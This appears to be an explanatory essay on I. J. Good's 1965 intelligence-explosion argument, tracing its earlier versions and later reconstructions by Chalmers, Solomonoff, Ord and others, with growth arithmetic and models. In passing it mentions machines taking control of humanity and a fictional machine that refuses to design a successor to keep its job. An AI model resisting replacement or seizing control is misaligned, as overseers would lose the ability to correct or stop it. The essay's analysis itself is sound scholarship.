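# I. J. Good's 1965 argument for an intelligence explosion and what it assumes about designing machines

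## Who I. J. Good was and what he argued in 1965

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical process in which a machine that is better than people at designing machines designs a better one, which designs a better one still, and so on, leaving human intelligence far behind. The British statistician Irving John Good (1916–2009) gave the idea its name and its best-known statement in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, a monograph dated 1965. He had been working towards this three-sentence statement for fourteen years.

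Good trained as a pure mathematician at Cambridge, where G. H. Hardy supervised his doctorate. On 27 May 1941 he reported to Hut 8 at Bletchley Park, the British codebreaking centre, and began work under Alan Turing on the naval Enigma, the German navy's cipher machine. According to *The Secret Life of I. J. Good* (Zabell, 2023), Good got his lifelong Bayesianism from Turing. Bayesianism is the view that a probability is a degree of belief, which one revises by a fixed rule as evidence comes in. Good could not reveal Turing's influence until 1976 because the wartime work was secret. He became a leading figure in the post-war revival of Bayesian statistics.

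He also had first-hand experience of computers. In 1943 he was one of a small group that helped specify the second version of Colossus, the large electronic machine that Bletchley Park used against a German teleprinter cipher. The curriculum vitae on Virginia Tech's site (2004) lists the rest of his career. He taught mathematics and electronic computing at Manchester for three years, then worked at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, for eleven, and then at the Admiralty Research Laboratory. For a few weeks in 1958 and 1959 he advised IBM, partly on the Perceptron, an early artificial neural network. From 1962 to 1964 he was a consultant to the Institute for Defense Analysis in the United States, and from 1964 to 1967 he held a joint post at Trinity College, Oxford, and the Atlas Computer Laboratory, a British government computing centre. He then moved to Virginia Tech and stayed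 there. The film director Stanley Kubrick visited him while making *2001: A Space Odyssey*, according to The Guardian's obituary, *Irving John "Jack" Good*.

### The monograph

Good first presented the material in two talks, at a conference on "biocommunications" in Los Angeles in October 1962 and at a meeting of electrical engineers in New York in January 1963. He called the second talk "The relevance of semantics to the economical construction of an artificial intelligence". His entry for that talk in Virginia Tech's *I.J. Good's Shorter Publications List* (2003) describes the monograph as a "much-expanded version". He completed a first draft in April 1963, while at the Institute for Defense Analysis, and amended it slightly in May 1964. Academic Press published it as pages 31 to 88 of the sixth volume of *Advances in Computers*. The volume is dated 1965, though later writers often cite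 it as 1966.

The title of the New York talk describes the 58-page monograph better than the monograph's own title does, because most of those pages concern memory, meaning and neural networks. Two sections take up about thirty pages. One treats recall as a problem in statistical information retrieval, and the other develops what Good called a subassembly theory of the brain. The psychologist Donald Hebb had proposed that a thought corresponds to a large group of neurons firing together, called a cell assembly. Good added smaller groups, called subassemblies, which stay active for a while after the full assembly has stopped firing and so help to activate the next one. In his theory, the meaning of a statement, for the person who recalls it, is physically a collection of such groups. Good wanted the theory because he expected the first ultraintelligent machine to contain a vast artificial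 neural network, and he hoped to explain how such a network could represent meaning economically.

Good discusses the explosion in a section of about four pages on what an ultraintelligent machine would be worth. He included the section because the machine would be very expensive and he had to consider whether it would repay the money. He took another writer's estimate that the economist J. M. Keynes had been worth at least 100,000 million pounds to the world, made that sum a unit, and suggested that the machine might be worth a million of them, a "megakeynes". He added that the sign was uncertain, meaning that the value could be negative. The famous passage is part of this half-joking case for a research budget, and it is about as long as his proposal, two pages later, for shuffling the pieces at the start of a chess game.

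### The passage

Good begins by defining an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". The machine must far surpass everyone at every intellectual activity, so one that beat every chess grandmaster but could do nothing else would not qualify, and neither would one that only equalled the best human scientist. Good offers no test for whether a machine meets the definition.

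Good argues that an ultraintelligent machine could design machines that are better than it is, because designing machines is one of the intellectual activities in his definition. He concludes that there would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind. He does not explain the steps that lead from one better machine to a runaway series of them.

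He concludes from this that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention "man need ever make", provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". The first part is the line that people quote most. In *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, an extract from a book for which he interviewed Good's friends, Barrat observes that writers often cut the passage off before the condition. The cut makes Good sound more cheerful than he was. In the full sentence, he assumes that people will not know how to control the machine and will have to ask it.

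Good puts the phrase "intelligence explosion" in quotation marks in the monograph but doesn't define it. He comes closest in a note to the 1962 essay *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, where he explains that by "explosive" he means far faster than has ever occurred before in any science. This does not commit him to growth without limit or to any particular curve, and later writers who attach equations to the idea are adding to what he said.

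Good was responding to B. V. Bowden, who had said on British television in August 1962 that there was no point in building a machine with the intelligence of a man, since it was easier to make human brains by the usual method. Good agreed that a machine of only ordinary intellect would be uneconomical. But he thought it "fairly probable" that anyone who could build one could get ultraintelligence for double the cost, and he took Bowden's remark as proof that highly intelligent people can overlook the intelligence explosion. His guess about doubling is separate from the three-sentence argument, which begins with an ultraintelligent machine that already exists. The guess explains why Good worried so little about how the first one would be built.

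In 1965 Good saw the matter as urgent and was, on balance, hopeful. The monograph opens with the claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. Barrat later found a biographical note that Good wrote in 1998, in the third person, for an award from a computing society. In it, Good suspected that the word "survival" should be replaced by "extinction", because international competition would make it impossible to stop the machines from taking over. He now doubted that the explosion would be good for people, but he did not withdraw the claim that it would happen.

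### Four versions, 1951 to 1965

Good cites three of his own earlier works in his sentence about the intelligence explosion: a book review from 1951, a lecture that IBM printed in 1959, and his 1962 essay. They are short, and they do not all make the same claim.

The review concerned a book on calculating machines by D. R. Hartree, who had left open whether machines would ever "think for themselves". Good suggested that a machine would probably cross the threshold from a man's intellectual inferior to his superior if it could do its own programming. He thought that if future machines could think in this sense, machines from before 1948 presumably could too, though perhaps inconveniently; they lacked a suitable program and a supply of random numbers. Good did not discuss an intelligence explosion in the review, or what would happen after a machine crossed the threshold.

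Good introduces the idea of an explosion in *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (1959), the text of a lecture he gave at IBM in December 1958. He says that once people have designed a good enough machine, they can have it design an even better one, and at that point "an 'explosion' will clearly occur". He expects people to hand over all the problems of science and technology to machines and no longer need to work. The result, he says, might be Utopia or the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handle the problem, so the important thing is to give them the aim of serving human beings.

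In the lecture, but not in the later versions, Good also said that a mechanical brain would probably not be really useful until it was near a "critical size". The phrase suggests he had nuclear chain reactions in mind. If he was right about this threshold, the world would pass very quickly from having no good machine to having a great many exceedingly good ones. He therefore valued the more modest work of simulating intelligence on ordinary computers, because he thought it would lengthen the transition and give people a chance to adapt.

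Turing expected machines to overtake people before Good did. In a 1951 text listed in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early arguments (Muehlhauser, 2012), he expected that thinking machines, once started, would soon "outstrip our feeble powers" and would at some stage take control. Turing's machines would do this by learning and improving. Muehlhauser credits Good's 1959 text with describing a particular mechanism, in which each machine designs the next.

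The 1962 essay appeared in *The Scientist Speculates*, an anthology of "partly-baked ideas" that Good edited. In it, he describes how people might build the first such machine. He suggests that the main difficulty may be matching the latent intelligence of a small lizard, because evolution took billions of years to produce a human baby and only about a million of those years to develop the human form. People could then progress from the lizard to a baby, and then to a baby Newton and better. They would educate this machine, teach it how it was built, and ask it to design a successor. "At this stage there would unquestionably be an explosive development in science," Good writes. He predicts major medical advances every month and suggests that human scientists might play a secondary role.

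Good allowed that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, in which case he would look to specially bred human geniuses instead, but he thought it "odds on" that there was none. His associate editor was less sure, and warned in a bracketed note at the end of the essay that some scientific problems might remain so intractable that even a very good artificial intelligence would take a very long time over them. The note's main example is psychical research, but the doubt applies to any science in which the obstacle is something other than a lack of intelligence.

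The 1965 version keeps the word "unquestionably" but changes almost everything around it. In 1951 the decisive ability was programming, which could leave the machine itself unchanged, but by 1958 it was designing a machine. The Perceptron may account for the shift. In a 1996 interview quoted by Barrat, Good recalled thinking that neural networks were as likely as programming to lead to an intelligent machine. Someone who thinks that will naturally care about what the machine is made of as well as its program.

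In 1965 Good generalised the argument again. The lecture and the essay had both relied on a guess that a machine would one day be good enough at one job, designing machines. The monograph replaces the guess with a definition. If a machine surpasses everyone at *every* intellectual activity, it surpasses everyone at design too, so Good seems to need no separate argument about its talent for engineering. This is neater, but much of the argument now depends on a subordinate clause that classes machine design as an intellectual activity. Good gives no reason for this classification, presumably because he thought it obvious.

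The explosion Good described also changed, from one of science in 1962 to one of intelligence in 1965. In the 1962 version, machines tackle the hardest problems and discoveries come rapidly. Either explosion could happen without the other. A fixed stock of very good machines might speed up medicine enormously without any of them producing a more intelligent successor, and medicine might still have to wait for clinical trials even if each new machine were more intelligent than the last.

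In 1958 Good predicted that a really useful artificial brain would take twenty years, multiplied or divided by one and a half, which means between the early 1970s and the late 1980s. In the 1962 essay he guessed 1978, and in the monograph he thought an ultraintelligent machine more probable than not "within the twentieth century". Both of these later forecasts failed, which counts against his sense of timing but not against his argument, since no step in it depends on when the first machine appears.

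### Two questions about design

Good's argument depends on design, in the sense of working out what a machine should be, as distinct from building, training and testing it. If thought alone can do this, then a machine that thinks better designs better, and Good's premise that designing machines is an intellectual activity supports his conclusion. If a designer also has to build prototypes, run experiments and wait for results, then better thinking removes only part of the difficulty, and the rest may determine how fast machines improve.

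Good's remarks suggest more than one view of how later machines would improve on earlier ones. A better machine might work on new principles, which no earlier machine used. It might be a refinement, the same kind of machine made faster, cheaper or more accurate, or an enlargement, with more of the same parts. In the 1962 essay, people ask the machine for a "far more economical and larger machine", which sounds like refinement and enlargement. In the introduction to the monograph, Good says that ultraintelligent machines will design all the later ones, and asks, "who am I to guess what principles they will devise?"

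## The argument step by step, and what it leaves unsaid

Good made his argument in three sentences, and the reader has to supply some of the steps. In full, it runs:

1. An ultraintelligent machine far surpasses every human at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine far surpasses every human at designing machines.
4. So it can design a machine better than itself.
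5. The better machine can design a better one still, and so on.
6. So there is an intelligence explosion.

Good classes design as an intellectual activity, says that the machine "could design even better machines", and goes straight from there to the explosion. As Ord observes in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Good's words imply that each new machine would design the next, but he doesn't say so explicitly.

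If design is purely intellectual, it follows from Good's definition of an ultraintelligent machine that the machine can design better than any human. The later steps need further assumptions. For each machine to design a better one, greater intelligence has to bring greater ability to design. For this to amount to an explosion, the improvements have to be large and fast enough. Somebody also has to want them, but Good moves from what the machine "could" design to what "would" happen and says little about why the machine or its owners would go ahead.

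Good needs an argument about machines designing better machines only for the intelligence explosion. Two of his best-known claims, that the machine would leave human intelligence far behind and that it would be the last invention people need ever make, follow almost directly from his definition of an ultraintelligent machine. A machine that far surpasses everyone at every intellectual activity has already left them behind, and it is a better inventor than any of them even if it never designs a successor.

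### How a machine could improve on itself

Good's argument depends on people having designed the first ultraintelligent machine. Without that premise, a machine that designs better than people might still be unable to design something better than itself. The philosopher David Chalmers makes the premise explicit in *The Singularity* (Chalmers, 2010), the best-known reconstruction of the argument. If the best machine people can design has intelligence H, then the first ultraintelligent machine has intelligence of at most H, because people designed it. But it is a better designer than they are, so it can design a machine with intelligence above H, and therefore above its own.

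The same reasoning applies to the successor, which is more intelligent than its designer and so can improve on anything its designer could have produced. If we add the premise that a more intelligent designer can always design a more intelligent machine, the result is an endless series of machines, each better than the last. This premise would fail if the best machine people could design were already the best possible. The reasoning also assumes that people designed the first machine in the ordinary sense, since copying a human brain neuron by neuron would show little about what they could design.

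A more serious problem is that Good compares the machine with any single person, but no single person would have designed it. Good recognized this when he wrote that many people would have to speculate boldly, and others build on a small scale, before anyone could draw up plans for the machine. In the meantime, he expected people working very closely with computers to perform the best intellectual feats. So a large group with good tools and years of accumulated work would design the first ultraintelligent machine. A machine can be better at design than each member of that group but worse than the group as a whole. An engineer who was better than every colleague in an aircraft firm at every task would still not design an airliner alone before the firm did. If the machine is in that engineer's position, the best machine it can design may fall short of H, and the series may never start.

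One reply is that the machine would inherit the group's work. In 1962 Good proposed teaching the machine how it was built, so that it would only need to find one improvement instead of reinventing itself. This makes a first better machine quite likely, but ultraintelligence has little to do with it, since the human designers could probably find an improvement too.

A stronger reply is that "the machine" might be many machines. In the same essay, Good pointed out that machines could communicate so closely that they would act as one, whereas human committees have to use "the slow medium of speech". He thought it would then be a matter of definition whether there was one machine or several. If there are several thousand, the comparison with a group of people looks very different. However, Good did not include this possibility in his 1965 definition, and he did not say how large a margin "far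 surpass" requires.

Later writers have tended to make the claim about groups rather than individuals. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) define an intelligence explosion as a process that leads to systems far more capable than "biological humanity as a whole". Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, replace Good's single machine with an automated research workforce that produces better AI systems, which in turn enlarge the workforce. They estimate that one leading AI developer's computers could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, if AI systems match experts and cost about as much to run as today's systems do. Such companies employ thousands of researchers. The machines would then outnumber the human researchers so heavily that the gap between surpassing any one person and surpassing a group would hardly matter,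 even though Chan and colleagues warn that extra researchers duplicate one another's work. But the estimate depends on the cost of running the systems and on how well many copies work together, and neither is part of Good's definition of ultraintelligence.

### Why repetition is not an explosion

Even if every machine in the series designs a better one, the total improvement can still be small. The table below shows the latest machine's capability as a multiple of the first machine's, under three patterns of improvement. A generation is one step from a machine to its successor.

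| Gain in each generation | After 5 generations | After 10 | After 50 | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% every time | 1.6 | 2.6 | 117 | No limit |
| 50%, 25%, 12.5%, halving each time | 2.3 | 2.4 | 2.4 | Levels off at about 2.4 |
| 50%, 33%, 25%, 20% and so on | 3.5 | 6 | 26 | No limit |

Constant gains of 10 percent per generation compound. Gains that start at 50 percent and halve each time produce better machines for several generations, but the constant gains eventually overtake them. Chalmers gives an example with smaller gains of 10, 5 and 2.5 percent and so on, which levels off about 21 percent above its start. In both halving series, every machine is better than its designer, but the total improvement is limited.

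Gains that keep shrinking can still add up to a total without limit, as the bottom row of the table shows. The sum 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 and so on never exceeds one, but 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 and so on eventually exceeds any number. So a critic of Good has to show that the gains shrink fast enough to keep their total finite, not just that each improvement is harder to find than the last.

In 1962, Good bet against a different limit, a "ceiling" that would leave machines very useful for retrieving information, translating, and writing music and poetry that seemed uninspired by the standards of gifted people. In a note, he considered the possibility that a brain above a certain size is too hard to organise, much as a firm or a country can be too large, which would explain why people are not more intelligent. He preferred other explanations, such as that neurons may be unable to shrink further without too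 much noise in their signals, or that a larger head might make people top-heavy. This last limit would not apply to a machine, which does not have to balance a head on a body.

Good bets that machine intelligence has no ceiling below the level of the best human minds. If there were such a ceiling, nobody could build the first ultraintelligent machine, and his argument could not start. His bet leaves open whether machines far above the human level would make smaller and smaller gains.

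The time each generation takes matters as much as the gain, because the same series of machines can arrive on very different schedules. Suppose each generation brings a 10 percent gain in capability and the first takes one year. If every later generation also takes a year, capability grows tenfold in about 25 years. If each takes twice as long as the one before, seven generations take 127 years, and the latest machine is slightly less than twice as capable as the first. If each takes half as long as the one before, the whole infinite series takes two years.

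Ord argues that people who model intelligence explosions have neglected this "generation time". He starts from a standard equation in which the growth of a machine's capability, A, depends on its present level:

dA/dt = kA^r

Here k is a constant, and r sets how strongly capability feeds back into its own growth. When r is 0, capability grows in a straight line. When r is 1, it grows exponentially, by the same percentage in every period. When r is above 1, it passes every finite level before some fixed date, which mathematicians call a singularity. Ord shows that growth can be faster than exponential without ending this way, though this equation has no such case. If dA/dt equals A log A, for example, capability eventually outgrows every exponential but is still finite at every date. Growth ends in a singularity when the times taken by successive small gains add up to a finite total as capability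 rises without limit.

He also shows that a singularity requires the generation time to approach zero, however large the improvement per generation. Chan and colleagues note that training a large AI system can now take three months or more. If every generation took three months, gains of 10 percent per generation would compound to 46 percent a year, which is fast but still ordinary exponential growth.

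Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, uses similar arithmetic to argue that believers in an intelligence explosion assume a great deal. Intelligence that grew by 2 percent a year would take almost 350 years to grow a thousandfold. If it doubled every two years, it would take 20 years. Most advocates expect faster growth than that. In a model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, reaches a thousand times its starting level within 17.9 months, and becomes infinite at 18 months. Thorstad warns that fast growth often slows, as with world population. A 1960 model implied that population would become infinite by 2026 if it kept growing on the same curve, but in 2019 the United Nations projected that it would level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

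He concludes that such growth deserves little credence without very strong evidence. This counts heavily against the models with a singularity, but less heavily against Good's argument, because by "explosive" Good meant only that progress would be far faster than in any science before. A burst of improvement that levelled off could still fit that meaning if it were large and quick enough.

The size of a gain in intelligence depends on the scale used, and there is no agreed scale for machine intelligence. Chalmers admits that if his version of the argument works on one measure of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail on another, such as the logarithm of the first. A series that runs 1, 2, 4, 8 on the original scale runs 0, 1, 2, 3 on a logarithmic scale to base two, so the same machines show an explosion with doubling gains on the first scale but only constant gains on the second. Chalmers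 answers that the measure has to fit the intuitive idea of intelligence. That is reasonable, but intuition gives little help in deciding whether one machine is 10 percent more intelligent than another.

### What "better" means

A machine can be better than its predecessor because it is more intelligent, better at designing machines, cheaper, or faster. Good does not separate these. By his definition, the first ultraintelligent machine is better than people in every intellectual respect, including design. The definition does not apply in the same way to its successors, which he calls "even better machines". The series continues only if they are better at designing machines than their predecessors.

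A machine can be good at several tasks without being good at improving itself. Ray Solomonoff, a pioneer of the mathematical theory of inductive inference, described a small example in *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (Solomonoff, 1985). Eurisko, a program by the AI researcher Douglas Lenat, had succeeded in several problem areas, but Lenat had not managed to get it to devise good heuristics, or rules of thumb, for itself.

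Chalmers deals with this by distinguishing two kinds of capacity within intelligence. A system with more of the first kind can create systems with still more of it. The second kind is what people care about, such as the ability to do science or make peace. An explosion in the first brings an explosion in the second only if the two are correlated. Chalmers gives programming ability as an example of a capacity that might increase in this way, and he thinks it an open question how many others would rise with it. He adds that the correlation can be indirect. His example is that better design ability may not make a system happier, but it may well help the system create happy systems.

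A successor could also be cheaper or faster without being more intelligent. If it has the same abilities at half the price, its owners can run twice as many copies, and if it is faster, it does more design work in a year. Either change would help machines match a large group of human designers. Chalmers therefore distinguishes an intelligence explosion from a "speed explosion", in which faster machines design faster machines, and says that either could happen without the other. He also considers the two happening together. If each machine needs two years of its own working time to design a successor that is twice as fast and 10 percent more intelligent, and this can go on indefinitely, then speed and intelligence both pass every finite level within four years. He does not expect this to happen literally, because the laws of physics set limits.

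Much recent mathematical work concerns machines that come to need less computing power for the same work. The economists' models treat AI labour as the product of computing power and efficiency, which avoids the difficulty of measuring intelligence. Ord says that such a model describes an efficiency explosion, or more precisely a labour explosion. He regards it as something of a lower bound, since AI systems could also research how to make themselves more intelligent, but he points out that models of efficiency alone leave out the process that Good named.

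### A version with the premises spelled out

Chalmers wanted a version of the argument in which anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which premise is false. He uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human, and "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++" is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. His premises are:

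- There will be AI before long, absent defeaters.
- If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after, absent defeaters.
- If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after, absent defeaters.

It follows that there will be AI++ before too long, absent defeaters. "Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades. Chalmers supports the claim that there will be AI by arguing that people could emulate a brain, and that if evolution could produce human intelligence without foresight, people should be able to as well. He argues that AI would lead to AI+ because whatever method produced the AI could be extended. He uses Good's own argument to support the last premise, since it starts from a machine that already surpasses everyone. Chalmers needs more from the argument than Good did, because it must work even if an AI+ is only slightly more intelligent than the cleverest person.

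The last premise depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, according to which increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. He also states it formally. Let G(x) be the intelligence of a system x, and let G′(x) be the intelligence of the most intelligent system that x can create. Then, whenever a is more intelligent than b:

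G′(a)/G′(b) ≥ G(a)/G(b)

Suppose that people can create a system 1.1 times as intelligent as themselves. By the thesis, that system is at least 1.1 times as good as people at creating intelligent systems, so it can create one at least 1.1 times as intelligent as itself. If this continues, each generation is at least 10 percent more intelligent than the one before, and 49 generations are enough for a hundredfold increase.

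The proportionality thesis is much stronger than the premise that a more intelligent designer can always design a more intelligent machine. Suppose design ability grows only with the square root of intelligence, so that a designer four times as intelligent produces a machine only twice as intelligent. If people could create a system 1.5 times as intelligent as themselves, the machines after it would reach 1.84, 2.03 and 2.14 times the human level, and the series would never pass 2.25. Each machine would still design a better machine than its own designer did. Good's reasoning supports the weaker premise, but the explosion needs the proportionality thesis or something close to it.

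Chalmers offers little evidence for the thesis. He says that a relatively small difference in design ability, such as the one between Turing and an average human, can be the difference between designing a computer and designing nothing of importance. This is one example, and it credits a single man with a machine that teams of engineers built. Chalmers does not claim certainty, and he calls diminishing returns perhaps the most serious of the structural obstacles, by which he means reasons why no capacity would feed on itself. He also observes that the thesis only has to hold within one kind of system, for enough generations to reach AI++. This helps his case a good deal, because many objections to endless growth do not apply to a few dozen generations.

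In *The Singularity: A Reply*, a later response to 26 commentaries, Chalmers answered the computer scientist Drew McDermott, who had objected that a series of ever-smaller increases reaches a limit. Chalmers pointed out that he had defined the series so that each increase has at least a fixed minimum size. This is correct, but it leaves open whether such a series would exist. Chalmers was mildly disappointed that none of the commentators had focused on the proportionality thesis, since he thought the success of his arguments might depend largely on it.

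Chalmers also passed on a parody from a teacher in one of his audiences. In it, a superteacher is someone whom we teach to surpass every existing teacher at teaching. Teaching teachers is a kind of teaching, so a superteacher could teach even better teachers, and there would "unquestionably" be a teaching explosion. The parody has the same form as Good's argument, but hardly anyone would believe its conclusion. Chalmers replies that it is unclear whether anyone can teach a superteacher, and that a teacher who is 10 percent better may not produce pupils who are 10 percent better, since the human brain limits what they can learn. A defender of Good can say that machines do not have that limit, but this does not follow from the definition of an ultraintelligent machine.

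Chalmers's phrase "absent defeaters" excludes cases in which something prevents intelligent systems from using their capacity to create intelligent systems. Situational defeaters include disasters, such as a nuclear war, and shortages of resources. Motivational defeaters include disinclination, when people or machines do not want to create a successor, and active prevention, when somebody stops them. He thinks motivational defeaters are the most likely. When he discussed prevention with cadets and staff at West Point, they agreed that the United States government would probably not try it, because a foreign power might then develop such machines first.

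Good's monograph mentions a science fiction story in which a machine refuses to design a better one because it does not want to lose its job. He replied that the machine could instead "gradually improve itself out of all recognition, by acquiring new equipment". His reply addresses a machine's fear of being replaced, but not the possibility that its owners forbid the improvement or that the machine foresees that it would no longer want the same things afterwards.

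Shortages are harder to classify than wars or refusals. A designer without enough equipment might have a capacity that circumstances prevent it from using, or it might lack the capacity. Chalmers concedes in a footnote that the line is blurry and says that this doesn't matter much for his purposes. But it matters a great deal for a forecast, because if a lack of computers counts as a defeater, his conclusion could be true even if that lack keeps machines from ever getting far beyond people.

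### An equation for the loop

Twenty-five years before Chalmers, Solomonoff turned a version of the loop into equations. He separated stages that Good had treated as one. One of his milestones is a machine with about the problem-solving ability of one human in fields such as mathematics and science. The next is a machine with about the capacity of the entire computer science community, and the last has many times that capacity. He thought the step from one human to the community would take about ten years. People would make ten thousand duplicates of the original machine, and the duplicates would need little training because one machine's memory can be copied into the next.

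In the model, c is the size of the computer science community, people and machines together, and it starts at 1. The computing power that a dollar buys is x, which also starts at 1, and R is the rate of spending on new machines. The equations are:

dc/dt = Rx

d(ln x)/dt = Ac

The top equation makes the community grow by the amount spent, times the computing power that each dollar buys. In the bottom one, the percentage rate at which computing gets cheaper is proportional to the size of the community. Solomonoff set A at 0.1733, so that the human community on its own would halve the cost of computing every four years. Together, the two equations give:

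dc/dt = A(c² − 1)/2 + R

Because c is squared, doubling the size of an already large community more than doubles its growth rate. For any positive rate of spending, c becomes infinite at a finite date. When R is 1, a year's spending at the starting price would buy machines equal to the entire human community, and Solomonoff puts the "infinity point" at 4.62 years. With a tenth of that spending he gives 11.11 years, and with a hundredth, 21.51. (Solving the equation again gives slightly shorter times of 4.5, 11.0 and 21.4 years.) Cutting spending a hundredfold makes the wait less than five times as long, because most of the acceleration comes from the community's own growth.

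Solomonoff based his forecast on the middle case. In 1985 he guessed that hardware with the power of a human brain would cost $10 million, so ten thousand such machines would cost $100 billion. After forty more years of falling prices they would cost $100 million, and with spending of $10 million a year, the infinity point would then come in about eleven years. He thought it very likely that the community would grow at least a hundredfold in those eleven years, but he did not expect an actual infinity, because infinities in science, he wrote, usually mean that the equations are ceasing to be valid.

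The result depends on machines contributing to research. If only people did the research, so that c stayed at 1 in the equation for the price of computing, prices would keep halving every four years and c would grow no faster than exponentially. The result also depends on research never getting harder. In the model, a community twice as large makes computing cheaper twice as fast, however cheap it already is. The history of chips suggests that research does get harder. Thorstad cites an economic review that found an eighteen-fold fall in the productivity of semiconductor research between 1971 and 2014. Solomonoff noted that computing had kept improving only because radically new technologies had arrived, from vacuum tubes to large-scale integrated circuits. For technologies not yet discovered, he wrote, "we only have a faith based on performance of the past".

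Solomonoff's machines become more numerous but not more intelligent. His model is therefore a good answer to the objection that a group of people designed the first machine, but it is a poor model of Good's explosion. In an afterthought, Solomonoff argued that the difference between having more machines and having a more intelligent one may be smaller than it looks. He wrote that it is better to have two experts "in the same head than two in the same room", because one large machine whose parts share everything in full detail should be more productive than many separate scientists who can only talk to one another.

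Solomonoff's equations contain no term for laboratories, chip factories or the time it takes to test a design. In them, the rate at which computing gets cheaper depends only on the number of computer scientists. He therefore treats their research as something that thought alone can do, as Good did when he classed the design of machines as an intellectual activity.

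## What Good thought designing a machine involves

Good called the design of machines one of the "intellectual activities", but he did not say it was *purely* intellectual. Chess and physics are both intellectual activities, but chess consists only of thinking, while physicists also build apparatus, run experiments and wait for results. An ultraintelligent machine would surpass every human at both, but it would still have to run some experiments to do physics.

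Good says a lot about how people would design the first machine, mostly in passages about neural networks that are unrelated to the explosion. He does not say in any of the four texts of 1951 to 1965 whether design is more like chess or more like physics.

### Signs that thought might be enough

Good does not mention materials, tests or time in the three sentences about the explosion. This is weak evidence that he thought designing a machine didn't require them, because such a short passage leaves out nearly everything, and in the next paragraph he describes a machine improving itself by acquiring new equipment.

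His 1951 review of Hartree, published in a statistical journal, is better evidence. Good wrote that getting a machine to think was "a question of producing a suitable programme". On this view, the hardware already existed and only the instructions still had to be worked out. Someone can do most of that at a desk, but programmers also make mistakes and find them by running the program. Good mentions this in passing when he notes that minor errors were easy to correct on the Eniac, an early electronic computer, because its instructions were plugged in by hand.

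In the 1959 lecture, Good gave reasons why people might succeed quickly where evolution had been slow. Natural evolution is "extremely wasteful and blind", he said, whereas people can control artificial selection intelligently. He also considered whether it might be easier to make life out of chemicals than to make an artificial brain, and objected that people can analyse conscious thought by introspection, which is no help in biochemistry. He admitted that introspection works less well on unconscious thought, and he believed the difficulty of designing automata lay in expressing in conscious terms what people do unconsciously. For example, people recognise a face at once even if they cannot draw it. If this is the main difficulty, a better thinker should make faster progress on it.

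In the lecture, Good also made his clearest remark on how theory can replace some experiments. Frank Rosenblatt, the psychologist who invented the Perceptron, was trying to prove theorems about which networks would learn to distinguish which kinds of shape. Good thought this worthwhile because relying on simulation alone might take a very large number of experiments, and correct theory would "cut the simulation work down considerably". Rosenblatt's theory had not yet saved much work, however. He had announced that his new mathematics superseded his old mathematics but was also incorrect. Good concluded that people would have to judge the designs largely by their experimental results, which, as far as he knew, Rosenblatt had not yet reported properly.

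### Why people would have to experiment

Good is much more explicit in the introduction to the monograph, where he writes that the correct choice of the machine's parameters, and "even of the design philosophy", will depend on successive approximation, using speculation, theory and experiment. A parameter here is a quantity such as the number of connections on each neuron. The design philosophy is more basic, and Good did not think people could settle even that by reasoning alone. He expected speculation to play its largest part early on, which was his excuse for writing such a speculative paper. He also said that others would have to build on a small scale before anyone could draw up plans, and that they might conceivably use DNA.

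One of Good's examples shows how expensive the experiments could become. The human cortex, flattened out, would be about 50 centimetres square and 2 millimetres thick. Good suspected that the thinness was important, and that a much thicker cortex might not be able to form the separate groups of neurons that, in his theory, correspond to thoughts. He wanted a mathematical theorem on the question, and suggested that if nobody could prove one, designers could run some smaller trials and then experiment with an artificial network measuring 50 by 10,000 by 10,000 neurons. That is five billion neurons, which is also his figure for the whole human cortex, so the designers would have to build a network about the size of the cortex to test one feature of it. At the ten dollars he allows elsewhere for an artificial neuron, the network would cost $50 billion.

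Smaller trials would be cheaper, but Good had reason to distrust them. In a note to the 1962 essay, Good reports that R. A. Fairthorne, who worked on information retrieval, warned that experiments on artificial neural networks with too few components can be very misleading. Fairthorne compared this to the "scale effect" in mechanical engineering, where a small model can behave differently from the full-sized structure. In the monograph, Good says that even if people knew all the parameters of the human cortex, they would still need theory to work out the right values for a model with fewer components.

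Good therefore wanted theory because he expected so much experiment. Without advances in theory, he writes, the amount of experimentation "might be prohibitive". He gives a small example of the kind of theory he means. Suppose that a proportion *b* of the cortex is active at any moment, and that each neuron has *m* inhibitory connections, any one of which can stop it from firing. If the connections are random, a neuron escapes all of them with probability (1 − *b*)^*m*. An active neuron must also escape inhibition from a central control region, so the active proportion has to be smaller than this:

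b < (1 − b)^m

If a fifteenth of the cortex is active, the formula allows at most 39 inhibitory connections per neuron. (A transcription of the monograph gives 52, which does not follow from the formula.) A designer who trusted the assumptions could rule out any larger number without building anything. But one assumption is that every pair of neurons in the brain is equally likely to be connected. Good called the assumptions artificial and said he meant the example only to illustrate how a quantitative theory might proceed.

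In discussing his theory of how the brain represents meaning, Good also says that a full quantitative theory would be hard to formulate and that the experiments would be "laborious and expensive". Some of those experiments would presumably be on brains. This matters for machine design because Good hoped to base the first machine partly on his theory of meaning.

### What the machine would cost

In the 1959 lecture, Good supposed that a machine good enough to design a better one might cost $100 million. In the monograph, he thought $100 billion might pay for simulating every neuron in a brain, at ten dollars each. Neither figure comes from a worked-out design. In the 1962 essay, he says he based his estimate on the number of neurons in the cortex, with perhaps a hundred branches each, and that it might be too high because electronic components would be about a million times faster than neurons.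 He also expected a machine with the latent intelligence of a baby to cost many times as much as one with that of a small lizard, but a machine equivalent to a baby Newton to cost only a small percentage more than one equivalent to an ordinary baby.

The table compares Good's costs with the value he gave the finished machine, a million "keynes" of £100,000 million each. It converts his figures at the exchange rate of the time, $2.80 to the pound.

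| | In keynes | In dollars |
|---|---|---|
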